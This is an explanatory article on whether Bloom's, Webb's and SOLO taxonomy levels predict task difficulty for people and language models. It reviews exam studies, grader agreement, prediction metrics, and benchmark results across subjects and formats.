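# Do human cognitive-complexity taxonomies predict which tasks AI systems fail?

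## What do these taxonomies grade, and what would count as predicting AI failure?

A cognitive-complexity taxonomy sorts educational tasks by the kind of thinking they demand, from recalling a date, near the bottom, to weighing the evidence for two rival theories, near the top. Teachers and examiners use these taxonomies to plan courses and to check that a test covers more than memory. Three widely used ones are Bloom's taxonomy, Webb's Depth of Knowledge and the SOLO taxonomy.

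AI researchers have begun to apply the same schemes to language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks (items) with a scoring rule. No benchmark covers everything people will later ask of a model, so an easy way to predict which tasks it will fail would be valuable. Taxonomy levels might provide one, because a teacher can assign a level just by reading the task, and it seems natural to expect models to fail more often on tasks that demand more thought from people. That expectation must be stated precisely before any data can count for or against it.

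### The three schemes

Benjamin Bloom, who helped run examinations at the University of Chicago, began his taxonomy to save examiners work. He wanted universities to share exam questions, which required common names for what each question measured. According to *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (Krathwohl, 2002), a group of measurement specialists met about twice a year from 1949 and published the scheme in 1956. The group treated the taxonomy's six levels as cumulative, so a student had to master each one before the next.

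The 2001 revision of Bloom's taxonomy turned the level names into verbs and swapped the top two. Remembering means retrieving knowledge from long-term memory, understanding means working out what a lesson or text means, and applying means carrying out a procedure in a given situation. Analysing means breaking material into parts and seeing how they relate, evaluating means judging by criteria, and creating means putting elements together into something new. The revision also added a second axis for the type of knowledge involved: factual, conceptual, procedural or metacognitive (knowledge about thinking, including one's own). It gave up the strict hierarchy as well. Krathwohl accepts that explaining something, which counts as understanding, can be more complex than executing a routine procedure, which counts as applying. Only the "center point" of each category should rise in complexity from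 one level to the next.

Norman Webb developed Depth of Knowledge in the late 1990s to check whether tests matched American states' published standards for what pupils should learn. Under the Michigan Assessment Consortium's *Webb Alignment Criteria*, a test matches a standard if it is as cognitively demanding as that standard. Webb (2023), in *An Inside Look at Webb's Depth of Knowledge*, warns against judging a task's level by its verb. Identifying the circle among some shapes is level 1, while identifying a strategy for improving school attendance from several sources of data is far more complex.

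John Biggs and Kevin Collis published the SOLO (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome) taxonomy in 1982, after studying how students' answers are structured. According to *A framework for assessment*, a guide from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, students at the lowest level miss the point, and those at the highest generalise beyond what the question gave.

| Scheme | Levels, lowest to highest | Original purpose |
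|---|---|---|
| Bloom (1956) | knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis, evaluation | sharing exam questions between universities |
| Revised Bloom (2001) | remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate, create | classifying learning goals, teaching and tests |
| Webb | 1: recall or reproduce a taught process; 2: relate concepts or use conceptual understanding; 3: abstract reasoning or non-routine problems in one sitting; 4: work at least as complex as level 3, with reflection over extended time | matching tests to standards |
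| SOLO | prestructural (misses the point), unistructural (one aspect), multistructural (several separate aspects), relational (aspects integrated), extended abstract (generalised) | judging the quality of students' answers |

Unlike the other two taxonomies, SOLO was designed to grade answers, and an answer's level is separate from its correctness. Auckland UniServices' *Cognitive Processes in asTTle* (2004), a report on a New Zealand school testing tool, gives sample answers to the question of why it gets dark at night. In the "relational" sample, the sun goes around the earth, which is wrong, but the answer earns that level because it connects the sun's motion to day and night. A level assigned after the answer is written can't be used to forecast whether the answer will be right. However, the New Zealand team also graded questions by the thinking they were likely to require, and those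 grades can serve as a predictor.

One of the team's questions shows pupils the planets in order from the sun, above a scale running from hot to cold, and asks them to explain how distance from the sun and temperature are related. Auckland UniServices grades this as relational, the fourth of SOLO's five levels, because the pupil has to combine two kinds of information. By the revised Bloom definitions, it belongs to "understand", the second of six levels, because it asks for an explanation. By Webb's, it is level 2 of four, because it involves a relationship between concepts. Claims that AI fails at "higher-level" tasks should therefore name the taxonomy being used.

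People also disagree within a single scheme. Auckland UniServices reports a study in which 30 teachers graded 19 multiple-choice items from Bloom's own book. They chose the correct Bloom level 40% of the time and came within one level 75% of the time, compared with 60% and 96% for SOLO. SOLO has fewer levels, and researchers who favour it ran the study, so the comparison may overstate its advantage. The low Bloom accuracy still matters, because a level that graders often get wrong will predict poorly even if the underlying idea is right.

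### Complexity, difficulty and ability

Complexity, in all these schemes, is a judgement about the thinking a task calls for. Difficulty is a count of who fails it. Brophy (2018), in *Module 3e. Difficulty and Cognitive Complexity*, a training module from the University of Florida, calls an item easy if more than 70% of students get it right and hard if fewer than 40% do. Those percentages depend on who sits the test. Suppose 35 of 100 twelve-year-olds answer an item correctly, and 95 of 100 astronomy students do. The item is hard for one group and easy for the other, though not a word of it has changed and its level is the same. What differs is ability, a property of the test-taker. (Item response theory, a family of statistical models, estimates abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers.)

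Webb's example of a task that is simple but hard is giving the 37th digit of pi from memory. It requires only recall, yet almost nobody can do it. Another example is saying what a fossa eats, because a person who has never come across this animal cannot work out the answer by thinking harder.

A question can also rank high on the SOLO scale and still be easy. In an example from Auckland UniServices, a child hears that Goldilocks ate the smallest bear's meal, broke a chair and napped in a bed that wasn't hers, and must say what sort of person would do that. The question is relational, a high level on the scale, because the child has to find what the three events have in common and turn that into a judgement of character. Most children who know the story could presumably answer "naughty".

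The number of steps is a poor indicator of complexity, and the teaching materials contradict each other on how to treat it. Brophy lists one-step problems as low complexity and multi-step problems as moderate. Webb counts correctly following a multi-step protocol as simple, because the steps are set in advance. Graders would therefore give a long but routine calculation different levels depending on which guide they had read.

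In *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* (1956), Bloom gives a reason to expect more complex tasks to be harder. If a simple behaviour A becomes part of a more complex behaviour AB, then people should solve problems that need only A more often than problems that need both A and B. This is hard to fault, because the chance of managing both A and B can't exceed the chance of managing A. But it applies only when the simple task is a component of the complex one. Judging Goldilocks doesn't require knowing the 37th digit of pi, so the argument gives no basis for predicting which of those two tasks more people will get right. Benchmarks consist mostly of unrelated items, so the argument has little application to them.

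A language model can answer a complex question well but do poorly on the simpler questions it rests on. Ko, Park and colleagues (2024) call this backward discrepancy in *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning*. They broke 91 complex science and mathematics questions into simpler ones using Webb's first three levels, then looked for failures in both directions. They left out level 4, which often involves interactive or creative work and rarely appears in standardised tests. A model that shows backward discrepancy has presumably reached its answer in a different way from the one the graders had in mind.

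Bloom's book concludes that nobody can classify a test question properly without knowing or assuming what the examinees have already been taught. The same algebra problem tests recall if a student remembers the solution, but application if the student has to reason it out. A teacher can make a fair guess about what a schoolchild has been taught, but outsiders usually cannot inspect the enormous body of text a language model learned from. That text may have included a question graded "analyse" together with its answer, so the label does not establish what the model does when it answers the question.

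### Three tests of prediction

The claim that a taxonomy predicts AI failure can be tested once it is split into parts. The weakest part is that a model's accuracy should fall as the level rises. A stronger part is that the model's success rates at each level, measured on one set of items, should predict its results on new items. Ideally, some of the new items come from a different benchmark (an out-of-distribution forecast), because a level can look informative within one benchmark by accident, for instance if most of the benchmark's "analyse" items happen to concern translation.

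The level should also help predict failure better than plain features of the item, such as its length or answer format, do alone. Suppose a model can answer 60% of items at every level correctly without guessing. The low-level items are multiple-choice with four options, and the high-level items require a written answer. On the low-level items, the model guesses on the remaining 40% and gets a quarter of them right, so it scores 70%. On the high-level items, it scores 60%. The ten-point drop comes from the answer format, not the thinking required. A fair test compares two forecasts for new items, one based on format and length alone and one that also uses the level.

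Each requirement needs a measure. For the trend, a common choice is the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. It runs from 1, when they agree completely, through 0 to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of things ranked and d is the difference between the two ranks of each. Say a model scores 90%, 70%, 75% and 50% on Webb's levels 1 to 4. Ranked from lowest to highest, those accuracies are 4, 2, 3 and 1. The differences from the level ranks are −3, 0, 0 and 3, their squares add up to 18, and ρ = 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. Accuracy mostly falls as the level rises, with one pair out of order.

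The usual measure for forecasts about single items is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a predictor gave chances of success of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three items the model went on to solve, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two items it failed. Of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, the predictor orders five correctly and gets one wrong (0.4 against 0.6), so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

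A taxonomy's levels can correlate strongly with average accuracy and still barely predict which items a model fails. If a model scores 61%, 60%, 59% and 58% on four levels with 100 items each, the Spearman correlation between level and average accuracy is a perfect −1. Yet the AUROC for predicting failure from level is about 0.51, barely above chance (0.5), because each level contains almost the same mixture of successes and failures. Reporting only the correlation across level averages can therefore make a taxonomy look much more useful than it is.

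Calibration error is the average gap between predicted chances of success and observed success rates. If a predictor gives ten items a 90% chance of success and the model solves seven of them, the gap is 20 points. If it gives another ten items a 50% chance and the model solves four, the gap is 10 points. The calibration error over the twenty items is 15 points, or 0.15. Low error matters when people act on the predictions, for example by sending every task with less than an 80% chance of success to a human.

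### What an average score leaves out

Good calibration alone is easy to achieve. A predictor that gives every item on a benchmark the model's average score there is well calibrated, but its AUROC is exactly 0.5 because it ranks no item above any other. The average therefore can't be used to tell which items the model will fail. A model that scores 70% on ten items fails three of them, and its average is the same for all 120 possible sets of three.

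Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *LLMs meet Bloom's Taxonomy*, found a case where failures cluster. They ran GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of many different subtasks. It averaged about 0.89 overall but scored about 0.48 on a subtask that asks what kind of error a translation has introduced. Predicting that subtask score from the average would have overestimated it by about 41 points. The subtask score is a better guide, but it gives every item in the subtask the same roughly even chance of success, so it can't predict which ones the model will get wrong.

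## Do the taxonomies predict what people find hard?

Bloom's and Webb's levels describe human thinking, so they should predict human failures more easily than those of language models. If an item's level is a poor predictor of whether people fail it, there isn't much reason to expect it to work better for models, which may reach their answers differently.

Bloom's group expected questions at higher levels to be harder and checked this against their own examinations. Students answered questions about specific facts correctly more often than questions about a field's general principles. They did better when they only had to know a principle than when they also had to apply it to a new situation. Questions requiring analysis or synthesis were harder than those requiring comprehension. When the group compared people's scores on a simple test and a complex one, more people scored high on the simple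 test and low on the complex one than the reverse. The group called this evidence "not entirely satisfactory" but saw an "unmistakable trend".

The comparison of scores shows that the complex test was harder, but not that its questions build on the skills tested by the simple one. More people will do well on an easy test and badly on a hard one than the reverse, even if the two tests are unrelated. The group also reported no results for evaluation, which was then the top level, or on whether synthesis is harder than analysis.

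### Results from later exams

Later studies disagree about whether a question's level is related to its difficulty. Kibble and Johnson (2011), in *Are faculty predictions or item taxonomies useful for estimating the outcome*, had eight physiology teachers label exam questions as knowledge, comprehension or application before students sat the exams. The correlation between level and student scores was −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. The teachers also guessed whether each question would be easy, moderate or hard. Those guesses correlated slightly better with scores, at −0.19, but were right only 48% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing.

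A larger study, *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* (Rush, Rankin and White, 2016), did find the expected trend. It graded 1,925 questions from a year of veterinary exams by level, and the share of correct answers fell as the level rose. Both results may be right, because a small effect can show up in 1,925 questions but be lost in the noise of about 300, the number in the physiology exams. Flaws in the questions also mattered. Students got 95% of questions right when at least one of the wrong options was implausible, compared with 80% of the others. A question with an implausible option can be easy whatever kind of thinking its author intended to test.

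Webb's Depth of Knowledge levels also seem to provide some information about difficulty. In *Text Complexity Versus Task Complexity*, Schneider, Chen and Heneger modelled the difficulty of reading questions using features of the passage and question. Depth of Knowledge added information that the other features did not, though so did question type. But *Theoretical Complexity vs. Rasch Item Difficulty in Reading Tests* warns that the harder questions in reading tests often measure lower-order abilities.

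Iran's entrance exam for PhD programmes shows the strongest link between level and difficulty. *Measuring cognitive levels in high-stakes testing* (2025) covers 1,000 applicants to English programmes, who answered 30 multiple-choice questions on grammar, vocabulary and reading. Six experts each marked the highest Bloom level that each question reached. They agreed that no question was at the apply, evaluate or create levels, which left remember, understand and analyse.

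The researchers then used a statistical model called G-DINA, which treats each level as a skill that a person either has or lacks. For each question, the model estimates how often people with the required skill answer correctly and how often people without it do. If a question requires several skills, it estimates a success rate for each combination. It then uses these rates to infer which skills each applicant probably has from their answers. Suppose people who have mastered "analyse" get each analysis question right 80% of the time, and everyone else 30%. An applicant who answers six of seven such questions correctly has probably mastered it.

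In the final grading, 27% of the questions were at the remember level, 50% at understand and 23% at analyse. The study reports that 56% of applicants had mastered remembering, 39% understanding and 28% analysing. The levels accounted for 45% of the variation in difficulty between questions, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.67. This relationship is far stronger than any in the physiology exams.

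There are two reasons to discount that figure. First, the researchers adjusted each expert's grading using the applicants' answers, then kept the grading that best fitted those answers by one statistical criterion. A grading made without seeing the answers might do worse. Second, the prediction came only from "remember" questions being easier than the rest. "Understand" and "analyse" questions had the same coefficient (0.929), so the analysis provides no evidence that "analyse" questions were harder than "understand" questions.

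The study's evidence for a hierarchy is also weak. The researchers inferred that each level depends on the ones below because few applicants had mastered only understanding (3%) or only analysing (2%). But about 20% of applicants had mastered a level without mastering everything beneath it, which a strict hierarchy would rule out. Most of these had mastered understanding and analysing but not remembering. The detailed results also conflict with the headline figures. The groups add up to mastery rates of about 43% for remembering, 47% for understanding and 39% for analysing, which would make understanding the most widely mastered level.

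Exams can also get harder without moving up the taxonomy. In *Automated Classification of Bloom's Taxonomy Levels for Japan's Information Technology Engineers Examinations* (2026), Seto, Flanagan and colleagues had two experts assign Bloom levels to 290 questions from a national system of exams. The system has four tiers, from basic computer literacy to specialist subjects such as database design and information security. The table gives the percentage of questions at each Bloom level.

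| Exam tier | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: basic literacy | 32.0 | 38.0 | 28.0 | 2.0 |
| 2: foundations | 31.7 | 33.3 | 30.0 | 5.0 |
| 3: applied | 33.8 | 37.5 | 23.8 | 5.0 |
| 4: specialist | 26.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 6.0 |

Questions at the apply or analyse level make up 30% of the lowest tier and 26% of the highest. Seto and colleagues suggest that the upper tiers are harder because they require deeper or more specialised knowledge. This fits Webb's point that recalling an obscure fact can be very hard. But the study has no success rates for individual questions, so it can't show whether a question's level affects its difficulty within a tier. It also leaves out the long written questions in the upper tiers, which may demand more analysis.

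*Inter-rater agreement in assigning cognitive demand to Life Sciences examination questions* (Dempster and Kirby, 2018) describes a similar result from an earlier comparison of two school biology exams, the International Baccalaureate's higher-level exam and South Africa's school-leaving exam. Both gave a similarly high share of marks to remembering, although the Baccalaureate's curriculum went deeper. When Dempster rescored the exams on four separate scales, including complexity and abstractness, the Baccalaureate was more demanding on all four. Bloom's levels didn't capture this difference because they don't measure how abstract or technical the material is.

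Practice can make a high-level question easy. Dempster and Kirby give the example of an essay on whether South Africa's natural environment will survive population growth. The essay covers all three of Bloom's upper levels, because candidates have to analyse several sources, evaluate which ones support their view and combine them into an argument. Most do well because the format is familiar and their teachers have coached them in it.

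This evidence comes mainly from the lower half of Bloom's scale. The physiology teachers used only three levels, and neither the Iranian nor the Japanese questions went above analyse. Only two of the 1,925 veterinary questions were at the top level. So these studies can't establish whether evaluating is harder than analysing, or whether creating is harder than either.

### How far graders agree

Dempster and Kirby also tested how consistently four experienced evaluators could assign levels to exam questions, using a version of Bloom's taxonomy with the top three levels merged into one. The evaluators classified the questions in three old exam papers together, classified those in nine more separately, and met again to discuss their disagreements. Each then classified 244 new questions alone. On average, two evaluators agreed on 49% to 66% of the questions, depending on the exam paper. On one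 65-question paper, one evaluator put 11 questions in the top category and another put one there.

The Iranian study reports no figure for agreement among its six experts, but they must have disagreed widely. Each expert was asked to assign a single level to each question, yet the study reports that pooling their gradings would have linked nearly every question to "remember", "understand" and "analyse" at once.

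*On the reliability of applying educational taxonomies* (Coleman, 2017) is more encouraging. Most of the 21 studies it reviewed found moderate to high agreement, though Coleman cautions that many didn't explain how they calculated agreement, and that studies with poor agreement are less likely to be published. In one exception, teachers and assessment experts graded 35 school mathematics goals twice, months apart. The experts gave the same answer both times in 51% of cases, and the teachers in only 25%.

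Questions are easier to classify when the taxonomy has fewer levels. In *Assessing the Inter-Rater Reliability and Accuracy of Pharmacy Faculty's Bloom's Taxonomy Classifications*, Karpen and Welch (2016) asked pharmacy teachers to classify six questions written to illustrate particular Bloom levels. The teachers chose the intended level 46% of the time, which rose to 82% when the researchers merged the six levels into three. Some of that gain comes from better odds of guessing correctly, which rise from one in six to one in three. The merged scale also makes fewer distinctions, so it is less useful as a predictor.

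Training can help raters agree much more closely. In *The process of developing a rubric to assess the cognitive complexity* (2020), three university staff used a three-level scale to rate multiple-choice questions written by medical students. They discussed their disagreements after each of three rounds, and their agreement rose from 0.63 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But the three had developed the rubric together, so a newcomer using it might not match them as closely.

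Disagreement limits how well a level can predict anything. The reliability of a set of grades is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between items, with the rest being error. If the errors are random, the correlation researchers observe is

r_observed = r_true × √(R_level × R_difficulty)

where r_true is the correlation they would find with perfect measurements, and the two R terms are the reliabilities of the levels and of the difficulty estimates. Suppose the true correlation between level and difficulty is 0.6 and thousands of people have taken the test, so the difficulty estimates are almost perfect. If the levels have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.6 × √0.5, or about 0.42. Even if the true correlation were a perfect 1, researchers would observe only about 0.71.

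Averaging several people's grades reduces this problem. If one grader's levels have a reliability of 0.5, the average of four equally good graders has a reliability of 0.8, provided their errors are independent. That raises the ceiling from 0.71 to about 0.89.

Inconsistency in how teachers assigned levels to questions probably doesn't explain the weak result in the physiology exams, though. Karpen and Welch measured agreement at 0.25 among the pharmacy teachers. If the physiology teachers' levels were that unreliable, correcting for it would only double the correlation, from −0.09 to −0.18. Errors that aren't random can also make the taxonomy appear to predict difficulty better than it does. This can happen when a teacher gives a question a high level because it looks hard, which is partly a guess at its difficulty.

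### What the levels were meant for

Defenders can reply that the taxonomies were never meant to predict failure. Central Rivers AEA, an education agency in Iowa, tells teachers that a Depth of Knowledge level describes the kind of thinking a task requires, not how difficult it is. A school can use the levels to see that it teaches pupils to reason about evidence but tests them only on definitions, a mismatch that matters even if pupils find both kinds of question equally hard.

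This is a good defence of Webb's scheme, but it only partly covers Bloom's. Bloom's group mainly wanted a shared vocabulary, and they compared the task to sorting library books into fiction and nonfiction, where neither label ranks above the other. But they also wrote that a taxonomy, unlike a simple classification, must follow a "real" order in the things it sorts, and they offered the exam results as evidence of such an order. It is therefore fair to judge Bloom's levels partly by whether higher ones are harder.

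People also use the levels to measure difficulty, whatever their designers intended. Dempster and Kirby describe a South African politician, Davis, who accused the body overseeing school exams of raising marks without evidence that the papers had become harder. Davis wanted officials to examine the papers' cognitive demand before looking at students' marks. Dempster and Kirby object that high demand doesn't make an exam difficult, and that looking at the marks is the only reliable way to find out how difficult it was.

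## Does AI accuracy fall as the taxonomy level rises?

In several tests, language models do worse on tasks at higher taxonomy levels, but in others their accuracy rises with the level or dips at the middle levels. The steepest decline comes from a test in which the task format also changes with the level.

### Early tests

Medical researchers began giving ChatGPT exams from their field soon after its release in late 2022. On a Brazilian radiology test, it answered 64.4% of lower-order questions correctly and 47.2% of higher-order ones.

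Other early results didn't fit that pattern. Huber and Niklaus describe a neurophysiology test in which scores didn't differ significantly between lower- and higher-order questions. They also describe a psychosomatic medicine test in which GPT-4 made most of its errors at the two lowest levels, "remember" and "understand", though this is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions called for each level. In two broader tests, one on student exercises and one on science questions, models did worst in the middle of the taxonomy. Zhai and colleagues also found no clear decline when they gave ChatGPT US science assessment items rated by cognitive demand.

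Ko and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to break questions at Webb's level 3 into simpler questions at levels 1 and 2. Because the simpler questions are components of the complex ones, a decline in accuracy at higher levels should be easy to find. At every level, models wrote out an answer, which was scored from 1 to 5 for factual correctness.

All eight models scored lower at level 3 than at level 1, but the gap varied a lot. Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, fell from 3.83 to 3.17, while the larger and newer Llama 3 70B fell only from 4.76 to 4.65. The smaller gap may partly come from the scoring, since an average of 4.76 on the easy level 1 questions is already close to the maximum of 5. Mistral 7B scored slightly higher at level 3 (4.00) than at level 2 (3.90).

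### Sorting existing benchmarks by level

It takes less work to add Bloom levels to existing benchmarks, as Huber and Niklaus did for 43 tasks. Two annotators with a background in computer science but not in teaching chose one level for each task. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the number of tasks at each level in brackets.

| Model | Remember (1) | Understand (11) | Apply (15) | Analyse (16) |
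|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99 | 89 | 93 | 76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90 | 68 | 79 | 59 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46 | 60 | 62 | 48 |

Huber and Niklaus conclude that models generally do better at the lower levels of the taxonomy. The results for GPT-4 and Llama 3 support this, with a Spearman correlation of −0.8 between level and accuracy, but the correlation for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, is +0.4.

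The "remember" column is the weakest part of the table because it comes from a single task, counting the objects in a list. That task probably doesn't test recall, because the question names every object. Claude sometimes failed by counting fruits that weren't on the list. Without that column, all three models do best on "apply" and worst on "analyse", so accuracy still doesn't fall steadily as the level rises.

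Seven other models, most of them much weaker, were tested only on the tasks from two of the benchmarks. Six of the seven did worse on "apply" than on "analyse". Flan-T5-XXL, for example, scored 86% on "understand", 15% on "apply" and 48% on "analyse". This is probably because many "apply" tasks involve arithmetic or other exact procedures, which older models handled badly and GPT-4 handled well. If so, "apply" was hard for these models because they lacked a particular skill, and it stopped being hard once models acquired it.

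Giving a whole task one level also hides differences between its questions. Huber and Niklaus point out that the college biology section of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, includes both simple factual questions and questions that require complex reasoning about specific scenarios.

### STEMVerse: different drops in different subjects

*STEMVerse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) avoided this problem by labelling individual questions. It pooled 20,374 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology from existing benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned each question a Bloom level, and graduate students in the relevant subjects checked a tenth of the labels.

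They then tested 16 small models from the Llama and Qwen families, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The largest is a fifth the size of Llama 3 70B from the previous table, so the results may be a poor guide to the leading models of 2026. The next table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of Qwen3-14B-Instruct, one of the best performers.

| Subject | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyse | Evaluate | Create |
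|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 79 | 0 | 64 | 39 | 60 | 0 |
| Biology | 42 | 72 | 32 | 61 | 72 | 100 |
| Physics | 53 | 83 | 26 | 39 | 56 | 0 |
| Chemistry | 49 | 92 | 27 | 37 | 60 | 0 |

Li and colleagues write that accuracy consistently peaks at "understand". This is roughly true of the three sciences, but in mathematics every model scored 0% at that level. Such an odd result suggests that the level contains very few mathematics questions.

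The other scores suggest how few questions there were. In chemistry, scores on "understand" move in steps of about 7.7 percentage points, which is consistent with 13 questions. Similar reasoning suggests about 30 questions in physics and 36 in biology. At the "create" level in biology, every model scored either 0% or 100%, so there may be only one question.

If the chemistry figure of 92% means 12 correct answers out of 13, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 99%. Even 67% is far above the model's 27% on "apply", so luck alone probably doesn't explain the peak. But the 13 questions could easily share a topic or come from the same easy source, in which case the peak would have little to do with understanding.

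Most of the questions are at the "apply" and "analyse" levels, so a comparison between these two is more reliable. In mathematics, all 16 models did worse on "analyse" than on "apply". In biology, physics and chemistry, all 16 did better on "analyse". Someone who concluded from the mathematics results that "analyse" questions are harder would be wrong about every model in the other three subjects. This is a serious problem for using taxonomy levels to forecast failures on new kinds of tasks.

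Li and colleagues attribute the drop in mathematics to a failure of reasoning, in which models can follow formulas but struggle to break down multi-stage problems. The drop could also reflect large differences in difficulty between the question sources, which in mathematics range from GSM8K's school word problems to olympiad problems. If GPT-4o mostly labelled the word problems "apply" and the olympiad problems "analyse", accuracy would drop between those levels because olympiad problems are hard. In physics, "apply" may include many university-level calculations, which would explain why models do so badly there. The published results can't separate these explanations, because they combine all the sources within each subject.

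The tables also show that Qwen3-14B-Instruct did better on "analyse" and "evaluate" questions than on "apply" questions in all three sciences, though each science has only about 10 to 18 "evaluate" questions. This result is evidence against one of the paper's conclusions, that models suffer "significant performance degradation at higher-order cognitive levels".

### The steep decline in medicine

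In *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the clearest downward trend in accuracy. They defined three levels based on Bloom's taxonomy and the stages of a doctor's training, then built tasks for each.

The low level consists of 3,611 multiple-choice exam questions. For the middle level, the researchers rewrote the same questions in three ways, so that a model has to judge whether a statement is true, check a proposed answer and correct it if it's wrong, or decide whether the right answer is among the options. The high level uses records of 2,176 hospital admissions, for which a model orders examinations, reads the results and makes a diagnosis.

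The researchers corrected for guessing with the formula

adjusted accuracy = (a − g) / (1 − g)

where a is the model's accuracy and g is the accuracy of random guessing. A model that gets 70% on four-option questions has an adjusted accuracy of (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%.

The table shows four models' results as percentages. The last column gives the share of high-level cases in which the model named the right diagnosis, regardless of which examinations it ordered.

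| Model | Low | Middle | High | High, diagnosis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 42 | 19 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 49 | 19 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65 | 45 | 16 | 40 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62 | 39 | 18 | 38 |

Most of the drop from middle to high comes from the scoring rule, which multiplies the credit for a correct diagnosis by the share of the patient's recorded examinations that the model ordered. If the model ordered three of ten recorded examinations, a correct diagnosis scores 0.3. When only the diagnosis counts, DeepSeek-V3 does better at the high level than at the middle one, and GPT-4o does equally well at both.

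The stricter rule is reasonable because a doctor who guesses correctly without ordering the necessary tests is dangerous. Zhou and colleagues argue that missing examinations are a real weakness of the models. But the other levels don't penalize missing examinations, so the 19% and the 42% don't measure the same thing.

Accuracy also depends heavily on task format within the middle level. DeepSeek-V3 scored 67% on checking and correcting answers, 54% on judging statements, and only 6% on deciding whether the right answer was among the options. All three tasks come from the same medical questions. The gap between the best and worst scores is 61 points, twice the gap between DeepSeek-V3's low- and middle-level averages.

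The tasks also get harder for people. Four clinicians who tried 100 of them got 68.8% right at the low level, 54.2% at the middle level and 23.5% at the high level. The levels, as built, therefore reflect difficulty for clinicians as well as for AI, but either the type of thinking or the change of format could explain the pattern.

Models trained to reason at length before answering had a smaller drop from the low level to the middle level. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, scored 82% at the low level and 66% at the middle, a drop of 16 points compared with about 30 for DeepSeek-V3. Its high-level score was still only 27%.

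### How a mix of formats can create a decline

Format can distort a comparison between levels even after a correction for guessing. Suppose a model answers 80% of multiple-choice questions and 50% of open questions correctly, whatever their level. At a low level, 90% of the questions are multiple-choice, so the model scores

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%.

At a high level, only 30% are multiple-choice, and it scores

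0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%.

Accuracy falls by 18 points because the mix of formats changes. Researchers can detect this by comparing levels within each format, or by giving every level the same mix. With equal numbers of each format, the model would score 65% at both levels.

The same thing can happen with any feature that affects accuracy and is more common at some levels than others. Subject is one such feature, as the physics and mathematics results show. Length is another, and Huber and Niklaus warn that long inputs may cause language models to make mistakes even when the length wouldn't trouble a person. The high-level medical task also involves several exchanges about a patient, while the low-level questions need only one answer. None of these studies reports a forecast based on such features alone, so they can't show how much knowing the level would improve it.

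When questions are so easy that a model gets nearly all of them right, or so hard that it does no better than guessing, its accuracy will be similar at every level of the taxonomy. This is weak evidence against the taxonomy, because the test was unlikely to show a difference even if one existed.

### The same scenario at four levels

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, controlled for much of this. They took recommended practices from guides to teaching, diet and stroke care, and had a language model write short scenarios in which a person fails to follow one of them. For example, a lecturer might take weeks to return students' work. The scenarios don't name the practice.

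Each scenario comes with four multiple-choice questions about the same practice, each at a different taxonomy level, so the topic, scenario and basic format stay the same as the level changes. The "remember" question asks which practice the person violated, the "understand" question asks which practice explains the problem, and the "apply" question asks what to do next time. The "analyse" question asks which practice fits the scenario best, and lists pros and cons for each option.

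Eight models answered 2,400 questions in each field. Their average accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

| Field | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 62 | 56 | 49 | 74 |
| Diet | 67 | 56 | 62 | 58 |
| Caregiving | 67 | 73 | 72 | 81 |

Chen and colleagues found significant differences in accuracy between levels, but the direction depended on the field. In teaching, accuracy fell over the first three levels, then jumped to its highest point at "analyse". In caregiving, it generally rose with level. In diet, "remember" was easiest and "understand" was hardest. A task's level can therefore help predict accuracy within one field, but the same pattern may not hold in another.

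Accuracy also varied widely between practices. Their statistical model gave a range of standard deviations between practices. With a value near the middle of that range, an AI model that scored 70% on an average practice would score about 42% on one that was one standard deviation harder. That drop of about 28 points is larger than the 11-point difference between the easiest and hardest levels in diet.

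A defender of the taxonomy could reasonably object that these questions don't represent its levels well. Spotting an unnamed practice in a story takes more than recall, so the "remember" questions may test understanding. The pros and cons in the "analyse" version may contain clues to the answer, which would explain why models did so well on it. Both objections show how hard it is to change a question's level without changing anything else.

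Mixtral 8×7B scored about 20% at every level in teaching, which is what random guessing would give on five options, so its flat results there can't be used to judge the effect of level. The other models include GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, released in 2024 and 2025. None of the tests described so far includes a leading model from 2026, so they can't establish whether accuracy falls at higher levels for today's best models.

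### What language models do as graders

Labelling thousands of questions by Bloom level is slow by hand, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. *RouterArena* (2025), a benchmark for systems that choose which model should answer a question, had DeepSeek-V3.1 and 18 student volunteers label the same 450 questions. They chose the same level for 54.9% of the questions and came within one level for 76.7%.

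*From Remembering to Metacognition* (Zhang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement of at least 90% between its labelling model, other models and human experts, but it counts a label as correct if it is off by no more than one level. This standard is very lenient when most questions are at low levels, because a grader who labelled everything "understand" would be correct for every "remember", "understand" or "apply" question.

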